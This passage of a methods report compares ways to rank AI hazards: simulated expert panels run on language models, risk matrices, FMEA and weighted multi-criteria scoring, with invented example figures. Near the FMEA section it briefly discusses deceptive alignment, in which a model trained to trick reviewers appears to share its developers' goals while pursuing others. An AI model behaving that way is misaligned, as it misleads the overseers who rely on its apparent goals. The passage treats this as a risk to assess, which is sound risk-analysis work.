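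The model also depends on seed questions that resemble the real ones. Bamber and colleagues used it in 2019 to ask 22 experts how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea, and they had decades of measurements to draw seed questions from. A company could draw good seed questions about destroyed data from its own logs, and some about voice-clone fraud from a bank's claims. For biological weapons, it could ask experts to predict the results of unpublished tests of what AI models can do. But an expert who predicts those results well may know little about how many people want to carry out an attack, and the expert's weight would not reflect that.

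### Language models as panellists

Language models could make panels much cheaper. In Lorenz and Fritz's Delphi, one model plays five experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and also writes the feedback between rounds. They tested three open-weight models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since overtaken the last two.

The main test used results from three cybersecurity benchmarks. The researchers hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it in a single round from the other agents' results. The two leading models' estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple average of the other agents' results. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two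 of the three benchmarks.

This is encouraging, but the task is easier than ranking hazards because the panel had a table of closely related results to work from. A panel on biological weapons would have no past attacks to compare. The models' uncertainty ranges were also less reliable than their central estimates, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

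Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts. On Murray and colleagues' malware questions, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, much less than the two human panels differed from each other. On ice sheets, both models' median estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the human median of 120 mm. The models and humans differed most on distant dates and open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers. Rankings of new hazards rely on such estimates.

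When one model plays five expert characters, their answers are not independent. In a first round of questions about ransomware, different characters on the same model differed by 2.4 points, while the same character on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Close agreement at the end of such a panel is therefore almost no guide to how certain the answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the spread in the first round and the differences between models.

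Other tests were less favourable. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models acting as security professionals with six human experts. The models gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and they agreed only moderately with each other and weakly with the humans. The humans also disagreed a good deal among themselves, so the weak match does not prove the models wrong, but the models' inconsistency is a problem either way.

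Models may also agree too readily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each participant's starting answer to a model. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how Shao scored them, partly because about a fifth of the people never posted. The models almost always posted. In comparisons that adjusted for such differences, the model groups' consensus rate was 34 to 44 percentage points higher than the human groups', and their agreement did not indicate whether the answer was right.

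Specialists in AI risk have not settled whether to use panels of simulated experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records both concern about how little these panels have been validated and strong interest in finding out whether they could replace human experts. It recommends putting simulated experts through the same structured process as people.

A company could already test its questions on several different models before a human Delphi. This costs little and can expose ambiguous wording, as it did with the ransomware payments. The company could also rerun the simulated panel when new evidence arrives. When Lorenz and Fritz added later ice measurements to the briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. A shift of that size in a simulated panel on coding agents would be a good reason to ask the human experts again.

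## Scoring with risk matrices and failure mode analysis

Once an organisation has collected estimates from records and experts, it has to turn them into a ranking. Many organisations use a risk matrix. Engineers and hospitals often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways a process can fail and scores each for severity, occurrence and detection. Both methods replace estimates with small whole numbers, which makes them easy to use but can put hazards in the wrong order.

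### Building a matrix

*Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT of a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, describes five steps for ranking events with a risk matrix. The organisation first chooses the grid's size and colours, most often five by five with green, yellow and red. It then lists the events to rate, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each, puts each event in its cell, and ranks the events by score.

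The events need to be specific, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of "wrong medical advice" in general. An AI company might define its four hazards as follows, counting each death as $10 million. The expected loss is the likelihood multiplied by the loss.

| Event in the next year (all figures invented) | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice kills three users | 60% | $30 million | $18 million |
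| A coding agent destroys a customer's live data | 30% | $2 million | $600,000 |
| Criminals use the company's voice tool for a wave of fraud | 5% | $20 million | $1 million |
| A chatbot helps an attacker kill 100,000 people with a biological weapon | 0.05% | $1 trillion | $500 million |

The matrix below uses the severity scale from the section on criteria, with its top two levels merged. Each cell's score is its likelihood category multiplied by its severity category. Scores of 15 or more are red, and scores below 5 are green.

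| Likelihood in a year | 1: under $1 million | 2: $1 million to under $10 million | 3: $10 million to under $100 million | 4: $100 million to under $10 billion | 5: $10 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: 10% or more | 5 yellow | 10 yellow: destroyed data | 15 red: medical advice | 20 red | 25 red |
| 4: 1% to under 10% | 4 green | 8 yellow | 12 yellow: voice-clone fraud | 16 red | 20 red |
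| 3: 0.1% to under 1% | 3 green | 6 yellow | 9 yellow | 12 yellow | 15 red |
| 2: 0.01% to under 0.1% | 2 green | 4 green | 6 yellow | 8 yellow | 10 yellow: biological weapon |
| 1: under 0.01% | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 yellow |

Medical advice ranks first, fraud second, and the biological weapon and destroyed data tie for last. But the weapon has the largest expected loss of the four, more than 800 times that of destroyed data.

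Risk matrices are popular because they are quick to fill in and easy to discuss. A group can complete one in a workshop without data and show it on one slide. Someone who thinks fraud is in the wrong cell can point to it and explain why. One grid can also hold clinical, financial and reputational risks, which Britain's National Health Service requires of its matrices. International standards recommend them, but Thomas and colleagues could not find a published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

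### Cox's three conditions

Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) examines when a matrix's colours agree with the underlying risk, defined as likelihood multiplied by severity. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions Cox proposed.

The first, weak consistency, requires every hazard in a red cell to have a higher risk than every hazard in a green one. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green cell. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1, and a green cell and a red cell both cover likelihoods from 0.4 to 0.6. The green cell covers severities from 0.4 to 0.6 and the red one from 0.6 to 0.8. A hazard in the green cell with a likelihood and severity of 0.59 has a risk of 0.35, while a hazard in the red cell with a likelihood of 0.41 and a severity of 0.61 has a risk of only 0.25.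 The same problem occurs at any shared edge, because lines of equal risk slope down across the grid while cell edges are vertical or horizontal. A consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

Under betweenness, a hazard whose likelihood and severity both rise gradually must pass through an intermediate colour between green and red. The third condition, consistent colouring, requires equal risks to have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox applies the condition only to red and green. For example, a cell must be red if its risks are at least as high as those in other red cells and none is as low as those in a green cell.

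Together, these conditions mean that on a grid with evenly divided axes, the bottom row and the left column must be entirely green, and the next row and column can't contain any red. A three-by-three or four-by-four matrix with three colours has only one valid colouring. In a five-row matrix, the bottom row covers every likelihood below 20%, so even a 15% chance of the worst possible outcome would have to be green.

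The AI company's matrix avoids that result by using tenfold likelihood categories. It also satisfies weak consistency, since every red cell has an expected loss of at least $1 million and every green cell has less. But it violates consistent colouring at the biological weapon's cell. The smallest expected loss there is 0.01% of $10 billion, or $1 million, so the cell should be red. It is yellow only because its score is 2 × 5 = 10. Most of the oil and gas industry papers that Thomas and colleagues examined also had inconsistent colours.

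### Ties and reversals

A matrix can also fail to separate hazards that differ greatly. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is that the categories are wide. In an example from JPT, a matrix's top category starts at $20 million, so a loss of that size falls in the same category as a $50 billion loss on the scale of BP's Macondo oil well blowout.

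Tenfold categories can also reverse the order of two hazards. Suppose one hazard has a 9% chance of causing a $9 million loss and another has an 11% chance of causing a $1.1 million loss. On the company's matrix, the first scores 4 × 2 = 8 and the second scores 5 × 2 = 10. But the first has an expected loss of $810,000, nearly seven times the second's $121,000. The order reverses because the likelihoods, though close, fall on either side of the 10% boundary, while the two very different losses fall in the same severity category.

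If the company moved that boundary to 8%, the two would tie. Thomas and colleagues varied the boundaries systematically and found that a small change could greatly alter the ranking. An organisation could test its own matrix by moving each boundary slightly and noting which hazards change rank.

Splitting a hazard into several entries can also change its colour. A 20% chance of losing $20 million scores 15, which is red. If a company listed the same hazard separately for ten products, each with a 2% chance of that loss, every entry would score 12, which is yellow, even though the total expected loss would still be $4 million. A matrix has no rule for how many yellow risks add up to a red one.

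The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* points out that assessors may not know which combination of likelihood and consequence to use, because a hazard such as fire can cause anything from no harm to several deaths. Wrong medical advice has the same problem. The company scored three deaths, but it could have scored the near certainty that some users would waste money on the wrong remedy. If those losses were less than $1 million, the hazard would have scored 5 instead of 15.

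### When the worst hazards are the rarest

Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be less likely.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, use a two-by-two matrix to explain how a risk matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. A hazard is high risk if both its likelihood and its severity are high, low risk if both are low, and medium risk otherwise. Suppose the boundary on each axis is 0.5, and the likelihood of each hazard is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a likelihood of 0.65, so the matrix rates it medium, although its risk (likelihood times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 has a likelihood of 0.4, so the matrix rates it low,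 although its risk is 0.14.

In this case, every hazard that the matrix rates medium has a risk below 0.125, and every hazard that it rates low has a risk of 0.125 or more. Anyone who used the matrix to decide which of a medium and a low hazard was riskier would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

The frequency and severity of AI hazards are often negatively correlated. Minor chatbot errors are common, while an attack that killed 100,000 people would be extremely rare. If a coding agent wiped a live database in every tenth session, customers would stop using it, so the failures that persist in popular products tend to be mild or rare. Developers also have reason to put their strongest safeguards on the most dangerous capabilities, which makes the worst outcomes less likely. Vatanpour and colleagues make a similar point about risk management in general.

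A matrix can rank hazards better than chance even when the correlation is negative. The four hazards form six pairs, and the company's matrix puts three in the right order, reverses two and ties one, which is slightly better than chance. But the two reversals and the tie all involve the biological weapon, which has by far the largest expected loss.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on twelve infections that can spread through donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. HIV, for example, was very severe but affected about one donor in a million, while Epstein-Barr virus was much milder and affected 90%. The matrix still put the colours in the right order, but the calculated risks of infections rated green varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3. The matrix reversed the order of risks only when the researchers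 added hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data.

The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical effect in this case. Their test was fairly lenient, though, because they placed each infection in a severity category by judgement and then used that category's value to calculate the "true" risk. The comparison therefore couldn't reveal errors in severity.

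### How people read matrices

People can misread even a sound matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants saw hypothetical flood risks either on a five-by-five matrix or in a short text, and answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which had fallen more in likelihood.

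In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix got an average of 7.6 questions right, compared with 7.2 for people who saw the text, but the difference was not significant. People who saw a matrix with larger cells towards the top right did slightly better, averaging 7.75.

The second experiment changed the labels on the axes, where each level represented a fivefold increase. The researchers explained this to everyone. People who saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 answered 7.6 questions correctly on average, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 answered 10.4. The improvement remained after the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the new labels directly.

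The labels may have helped more than the grid did. With the new labels and a separate key, people who read text scored 10.9, compared with 10.3 for people who used the standard matrix. But people who read text did worse than those who used the matrix when the sentences themselves included the details from the key. Most participants were new to risk matrices, so professionals might do better.

Colours cause a different problem. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Which risk should I fix?* that people favoured changes that moved a risk into a cell of another colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. On the AI company's matrix, reducing the likelihood of the three deaths from 60% to 11% would prevent an expected $14.7 million of harm but leave the hazard red. A further cut to 9% would prevent only another $600,000 of expected harm but turn the hazard yellow. A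 manager who wanted fewer hazards in red cells might look for those just above a colour boundary instead of those where they could prevent the most harm.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a process one step at a time. The aerospace and car industries have used it widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. A team with varied expertise first draws the process as a flowchart. For a coding agent, the steps might be reading the request, selecting files, asking for confirmation, deleting the files and checking the result. The team then lists the ways each step could fail, along with the causes and effects of each failure.

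Next, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000, and usually deals with the highest numbers first.

| Failure mode (all scores invented) | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
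| The agent deletes a live database and its backups | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| The agent deletes temporary files that another program needs | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |

The catastrophic failure ranks below the moderate one because the scale specifies that a 10 is worse than a 3, but not how much worse. Suppose losing the database costs $10 million, happens once in ten years, and goes undetected until it is too late in one case out of ten. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If deleting the temporary files costs $1,000, happens ten times a year and goes undetected 40% of the time, the expected loss is $4,000 a year, one twenty-fifth as much, even though this failure has the higher priority number.

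*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes several related problems that Bowles identified. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as priority numbers, and some of them can represent very different failures. For example, 24 combinations of scores give 120. The effect of changing one score also depends on the other two. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points if the other scores are both 8, while raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 if they are 3 and 8. Bowles argued that comparing priority numbers generally requires a measure of how much a point on one scale is worth on another, which multi-criteria methods supply through explicit weights.

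Hospitals still multiply the scores, and their thresholds for action vary. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* selected failures with a priority number of at least 100 for further evaluation, partly to keep the workload manageable. *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* classed anything below 125 as low risk, based on the department's experience. Under either rule, the agent that deletes a database and its backups would receive no further attention.

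### Whether different teams agree

Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams from two teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. Both teams analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They divided the process into similar steps and each identified 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams' severity, detection and priority scores also differed markedly. A hospital's priorities would therefore have depended on which team it asked.

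The researchers then compared the teams' findings with the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type that the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which neither team had listed even though they were the most commonly reported failure. A team that maps the actions people take may easily overlook omissions. An AI company could make the same mistake by listing the ways an agent might damage a backup but not the possibility that it never makes one.

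The teams' scores didn't match the incident reports either. The teams expected most failures to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams mostly gave severity scores between 5 and 7, but the reporters rated the harm as none or minor. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst effects, whereas the reporters had seen what actually happened.

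This doesn't prove the teams were wrong about frequency, because hospital databases miss most incidents. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which spontaneous reports captured only 1% of prescribing errors. At that rate, a failure that happened every month would produce about one report every eight years. The missed doses are stronger evidence against the teams, since under-reporting can't explain why their lists omitted a failure staff had reported seven times.

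Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that a team could reach different priorities depending on whether it averaged its members' scores or agreed on scores through discussion. They prefer discussion because it brings out the reasons for disagreements. A company could do both by collecting private scores first, as in a Delphi study, and then discussing only the failures on which the scores differ widely.

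FMEA also takes time that staff may not have. In a six-month trial reported in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in children's and adolescent hospital care proposed 19 topics but completed only eight analyses, and seven of the others failed for lack of time. Shebl and colleagues still see value in bringing a team together to map a process and discuss what could go wrong, but they don't think potential failures need numerical scores.

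### Recent uses on AI systems

AI researchers have begun to adapt the mapping part of FMEA. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that links each failure mode to its causes, the signals that could reveal it and the controls that could prevent or limit it. The method covers tools and organisations as well as models, so a team assessing a coding agent might consider what happens if a database's interface changes, or if nobody knows who should respond to an alert.

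Language models can also help find failures that a team has overlooked. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, medical physicists and software developers analysed a radiotherapy tool they had worked with for at least three years. Each asked a model of their choice to suggest failure modes, and they used different prompts to get as many ideas as possible. Varied prompts suit the listing stage, where people can discard bad suggestions, but scoring needs consistency, which varied prompts would reduce.

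Severity scores for AI often rest on little evidence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by the scope and reversibility of the harm, the agent's autonomy and the chance of detecting the failure in time, but describes its ratings as illustrative and unvalidated. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

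One way to deal with missing evidence is to assume the worst. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scores the ways a benchmark could mislead its users. Every failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1, which falls only if the benchmark's developers have taken measures against it. An AI company could use the same rule to stop product teams from getting a low score by not investigating a hazard. But a trivial hazard that nobody has studied could then outrank a serious one that the company has partly controlled.

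*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies an extension of FMEA to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. In its example, the cause is training that rewards the model for tricking human reviewers. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as low but not zero, and concludes that the "extreme criticality score" justifies a significant investment in further study and mitigation. Multiplying ranks would not support that conclusion. A severity of 10 and an occurrence of 2 would give only 20 out of 100, so the case for investing depends on weighting catastrophes more heavily than their rank does.

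### Screening and repairs

Defenders of matrices often accept many of these criticisms and recommend using them only for screening and discussion. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the matrix a broad-brush technique that should not be the only one used for complex or high-consequence issues, but says it can identify issues that need closer study. Vatanpour and colleagues think that building a matrix can start a useful discussion, as long as its output isn't treated as the decision.

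*AI Harmonics* (2025) defends ordinal scales, which rank harms without specifying the distances between them. People may agree on which of two harms is worse, such as a psychological harm and a financial one, even if nobody can measure how much worse it is. This is a good reason to sort harms by severity, but it doesn't justify multiplying the ranks by anything.

Screening is safe only if the hazards it discards are small, but a matrix with badly chosen colours can discard a rare catastrophe. A guest article on the website of Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and checking that the critical controls work.

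The simplest way for an organisation to improve its existing risk matrix is to give every category numerical bounds, so that "unlikely" means the same to a doctor and an engineer. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for value ranges, ratio scales and probability distributions.

Logarithmic scales are another fix. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* uses likelihood levels that each cover a factor of ten, and a table that converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. A company could do something similar by rounding each estimate down to a power of ten and adding the exponents, which is equivalent to multiplying the rounded estimates. For example, if voice-clone fraud has a 5% likelihood and would cause a $20 million loss, those round down to 1% (10⁻²) and $10 million (10⁷), so its score is −2 + 7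 = 5.

| Event (all figures invented) | Likelihood exponent | Loss exponent | Sum | Score on the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | −4 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Wrong medical advice | −1 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| Voice-clone fraud | −2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Destroyed data | −1 | 6 | 5 | 10 |

The biological weapon now comes first. Rounding can still cause errors, because a sum of 5 covers any expected loss from $100,000 to just under $10 million. If the estimates are correct, two hazards whose sums differ by at least two must be in the right order. If the sums differ by less, the company should compare the expected losses directly. In the earlier pair, for example, the 9% chance of losing $9 million has a sum of 4 and the 11% chance of losing $1.1 million has a sum of 5, so the hazard with the smaller expected loss still ranks higher.

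The third repair is a separate rule requiring a detailed study of any hazard that could plausibly reach the top severity category, however unlikely it seems. In an FMEA, the rule could cover any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, which would include the deleted database and backups. To keep the list short, the company could require a written account of how each hazard would lead to catastrophe.

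Such a rule is most useful when the likelihood estimate is little more than a guess. If the true chance of the biological attack were a tenth of the company's estimate, the expected loss would be $50 million, still the largest of the four.

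## Weighting several criteria

The explicit weights in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) improve on multiplying FMEA scores only if people choose the weights properly and it makes sense to add the criteria.

### The additive model

In the most common form of MCDA, the analyst scores each option on every criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds the results:

**V = Σ wᵢvᵢ**

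The score *vᵢ* usually runs from 0 to 100, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. When the options are hazards, a higher total means a higher priority.

A score should reflect how much a result matters, which isn't always proportional to its size. The British civil service's Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), recommends drawing a curve that converts size into a score. People first choose the two ends of the scale and score them 0 and 100. They then give 50 to the result halfway between the ends in importance, and find the points for 25 and 75 in the same way. Suppose a company's scale runs from 0 to 1,000 customers losing data in a year. If its managers think the first 200 losses matter as much as the next 800, 200 customers should score 50.

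In direct rating, a quicker method, people give 0 to the lowest option on the list and 100 to the highest, then place the rest by judgement. The scores mix up how an option performs with how much people care about that performance, and they depend on which options are on the list.

The zero on these scales is often arbitrary, so only the differences between totals are meaningful. A hazard that scores 80 is not necessarily twice as serious as one that scores 40, and a company shouldn't give it twice the budget on that basis.

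Adding scores also requires the criteria to be independent. They must not overlap, because overlapping criteria count the same thing twice, as the section on criteria explained. The trade-off between any two criteria must also not depend on a third. The Government Analysis Function suggests listening for the words "it depends". The additive model doesn't fit if managers can't say how much extra severity would make up for a hazard being easier to notice because it depends on how often the hazard occurs.

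### Swing weights

Asking people how important each criterion is can produce misleading weights, because a weight should also reflect how much the options differ on that criterion. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, another British government guide, gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice.

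In swing weighting, managers instead judge how much a move from one end of each scale to the other matters. They could imagine a hazard at the bottom of every scale and decide which single criterion they would least like to see rise to the top. They then give that swing 100 points and rate the others against it. If likelihood gets 100, severity 60 and difficulty of noticing 40, dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

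The weights therefore apply only to the scales for which they were set. If the company raised the top of its severity scale from ten deaths to 100,000, the swing would be much larger and the weight would have to rise.

The table below scores three of the hazards with two sets of weights, listed in the order severity, likelihood, difficulty of noticing. The second set comes from managers who think the swing in severity matters three times as much as the swing in either of the other two criteria.

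| All figures invented | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of noticing | Total with 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Total with 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | 40 | 90 | 60 | 69 | 54 |
| Destroyed data | 50 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 52 |
| Biological weapon | 100 | 10 | 70 | 49 | 76 |

With the first set of weights, wrong medical advice scores 0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 69 and comes first. With the second set, the biological weapon moves from last place to first, although the evidence about it hasn't changed.

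### Why likelihood and severity should not be added

A more basic fault of both rankings is that they can give a high score to an impossible event, which should score 0 however terrible it would be. Suppose a likelihood score of 0 means that the event can't happen, and the company learns that this is true of the biological attack. With the second set of weights, the attack would still score 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 70 = 74 and stay in first place, 20 points ahead of wrong medical advice.

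Likelihood and severity should be multiplied because severity matters in proportion to likelihood. Adding them works only on logarithmic scales, like the exponents in the previous section. A tenfold rise in likelihood must then count exactly as much as a tenfold rise in severity, so there are no weights to choose.

A better approach is to calculate the expected harm of each kind first and add those amounts. The previous section's invented events give these figures:

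| Expected harm in a year (all figures invented) | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | 50 | – |
| Wrong medical advice | 1.8 | – |
| Voice-clone fraud | – | $1 million |
| Destroyed data | – | $600,000 |

A 0.05% chance of 100,000 deaths gives 50 expected deaths, and a 60% chance of three deaths gives 1.8. Deaths and dollars can be added because a death is equally bad whatever else people lose. The company needs only one weight, the amount of money it treats as equivalent to a death.

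The order now depends much less on that weight. Fraud would rank above wrong medical advice only if the company valued a death at less than about $560,000, and no value would put medical advice above the biological weapon. The likelihood of the attack matters more, since medical advice would rank first if that likelihood were below 0.0018%. The company's estimate might well be wrong by that much, but the likelihood is a question of fact, which evidence could in principle settle.

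How fast exposure is growing, how reversible the harm is and how hard it is to notice all affect the amount of harm, so they should be part of the harm estimate, not separate scores added to it. A separate criterion should be something that could stay the same if the amount of harm changed, such as whether the law specifically requires the company to manage the hazard. If hazards are being ranked by size, weights are mainly useful for comparing different kinds of harm.

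The severity ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey, rightly multiplies severity by probability. Its weakness is that the severity levels are equally spaced, which puts voice-clone fraud above the biological weapon in the invented example in the section on Delphi. If the five levels were worth 0, 1, 5, 25 and 100 instead, the same answers would put the weapon first, with a score of about 25 against 15 for the fraud. A panel could choose such values before rating any risks.

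### Compensation and vetoes

The additive model is compensatory, meaning a reassuring score on one criterion can cancel out an alarming score on another. In the first ranking above, the biological weapon had the highest possible severity score but still came last.

One remedy is a veto, a threshold that overrides the total. British government appraisers drop any option that fails a critical requirement, however good it is otherwise. For hazards, a veto instead keeps any entry that crosses the threshold on the priority list, whatever its total. A company could decide, for example, that any hazard with at least a 0.01% yearly chance of killing 1,000 people must have an owner and a funded plan. The minimum likelihood keeps out far-fetched scenarios.

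A veto creates a sharp cutoff, so a hazard with a 0.009% chance would miss the list and one with a 0.011% chance would be on it. That is tolerable if someone looks closely at the hazards just below the threshold. The company should also set the threshold before it sees the estimates. Otherwise, a manager who doesn't want to pay for a plan can argue for a slightly higher threshold.

Outranking methods compare options in pairs and limit how far a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. They only rank the options, so the company couldn't use the result to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

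Expected harm is also compensatory, since a 0.05% chance of 100,000 deaths counts the same as 50 certain deaths. Some people would accept 60 certain deaths to avoid that gamble, perhaps because a society can recover from many small losses more easily than from one huge one. Standard MCDA doesn't measure this attitude to risk. A version based on expected utility does, through questions about which gambles people would accept, and the Government Analysis Function recommends it where attitude to risk is important. Many people find such questions hard to answer, so a veto may be a more practical way to give catastrophes extra priority.

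### PriTec in Spain

Spanish health agencies have used weighted criteria for years. In 2009, the Galician agency avalia-t built a web tool called PriTec to choose which technologies to monitor after hospitals adopted them. Sergas' *Prioritisation of new health technologies for post-introduction observation* describes an early version, in which users scored 14 criteria from 1 to 9 across four domains: population (35% of the total), safety (25%), technology (20%), and organisation and costs (20%).

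The agency later adapted PriTec to help Spain's national network of assessment agencies decide what to evaluate. According to avalia-t's *PriTec Tool*, this version had 17 criteria in five domains. The weights came from 16 managers, 12 clinicians and 12 patients or their representatives. Each divided 100% among the domains, saw the others' answers and could then revise their own. The full report, avalia-t's *Herramienta PriTec*, gives the median weights:

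| Domain | Managers | Clinicians | Patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness or condition | 31% | 39.5% | 37.5% | 33% |
| Results compared with alternatives | 26% | 24.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| Economic impact | 21% | 17% | 12.5% | 20.5% |
| Effects of implementation | 13.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Diffusion, such as demand and adoption | 8.5% | 9.5% | 15% | 10.5% |

All three groups put illness first and results second. The agency found no significant differences between the groups, but with 12 to 16 people in each, it could easily have missed a real one. For instance, managers gave economic impact a weight of 21%, while patients gave it 12.5%.

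PriTec handles overlap between criteria well. During testing, the developers dropped variation in clinical practice because it overlapped with unmet need, and merged two criteria about clinical benefit. The weighting is weaker, because the panel divided the 100% by relative importance, not by swings. If all the technologies on a list treated equally serious illnesses, severity would still carry its full weight even though it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

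The tool also adds the score for an illness's severity to the score for its frequency, although the total burden depends on their product. This may be partly deliberate. Under the network's previous criteria, assessors had to consider how common a condition was without forgetting rare diseases, and adding the scores gives a rare but severe disease a better chance of ranking highly. That is reasonable for choosing which treatments to study, but it would distort a ranking of hazards by size.

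Thirteen regions tried the tool on 44 proposals in 2017. The proposals' median total scores ranged from about 34 to 56 out of 100. For a typical proposal, the middle half of the regions' scores spanned 15 to 20 points, which is most of the gap between the highest and lowest medians, so the order of proposals in the middle of the list meant little. Scorers also left some cost and budget criteria blank in up to 29.5% of cases, often because the application forms lacked the information. An AI company would probably have the same trouble with any criterion its product teams have no data on.

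The agency presents PriTec as an aid to decisions, not a way to set final priorities. *OP71 PriTec Tool 2* (2022) describes a newer version with 15 criteria. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Spain's network also uses PriTec to prioritise technologies in its horizon scanning.

### Italy's COVID-19 assessments

In 2020, companies were offering Italy's national health institute large numbers of products against COVID-19, and it needed a faster way to assess them. *Multi–Criteria–Decision–Analysis (MCDA) for the Horizon Scanning of Health Innovations* (Ruggeri, Cadeddu and colleagues, 2020) describes how six of the institute's staff scored each product from 1 to 7 on value and on risk in several areas, such as safety, cost and ethics. Keeping value and risk separate limited compensation, because a large benefit couldn't hide a large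 danger.

The team took three sets of weights from earlier publications to represent patients, health professionals and decision-makers. The patients' weights were 15% for economic criteria, 45% for clinical and 40% for ethical ones, while the decision-makers' were 35%, 35% and 30%. The team then varied each set of weights 1,000 times in a simulation. A protective face device with built-in sensors fell in the "danger zone" of high risk and low value in 80% to 90% of runs, depending on the perspective, and the team advised against assessing it further. A contact-tracing app fell in the "comfort zone" of low risk and high value in 90% to 97% of runs and received a full assessment.

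These percentages show that the results did not depend much on the weights. They don't measure how likely the app was to be safe or useful, because the simulation left the six experts' scores unchanged. The boundaries between zones are a bigger problem. Ruggeri and colleagues call them arbitrary and set them at 3.5, which they describe as the average of a 1-to-7 scale, although the midpoint is 4. The published totals for both products are all above 5, so the boundaries, read literally, would put both products in the zone for high risk and high value.

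### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives weights by comparing criteria two at a time. An expert says which of the two is more important and by how much, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). If severity is three times as important as likelihood and three times as important as difficulty of noticing, and the last two are equally important, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which rank the biological weapon first.

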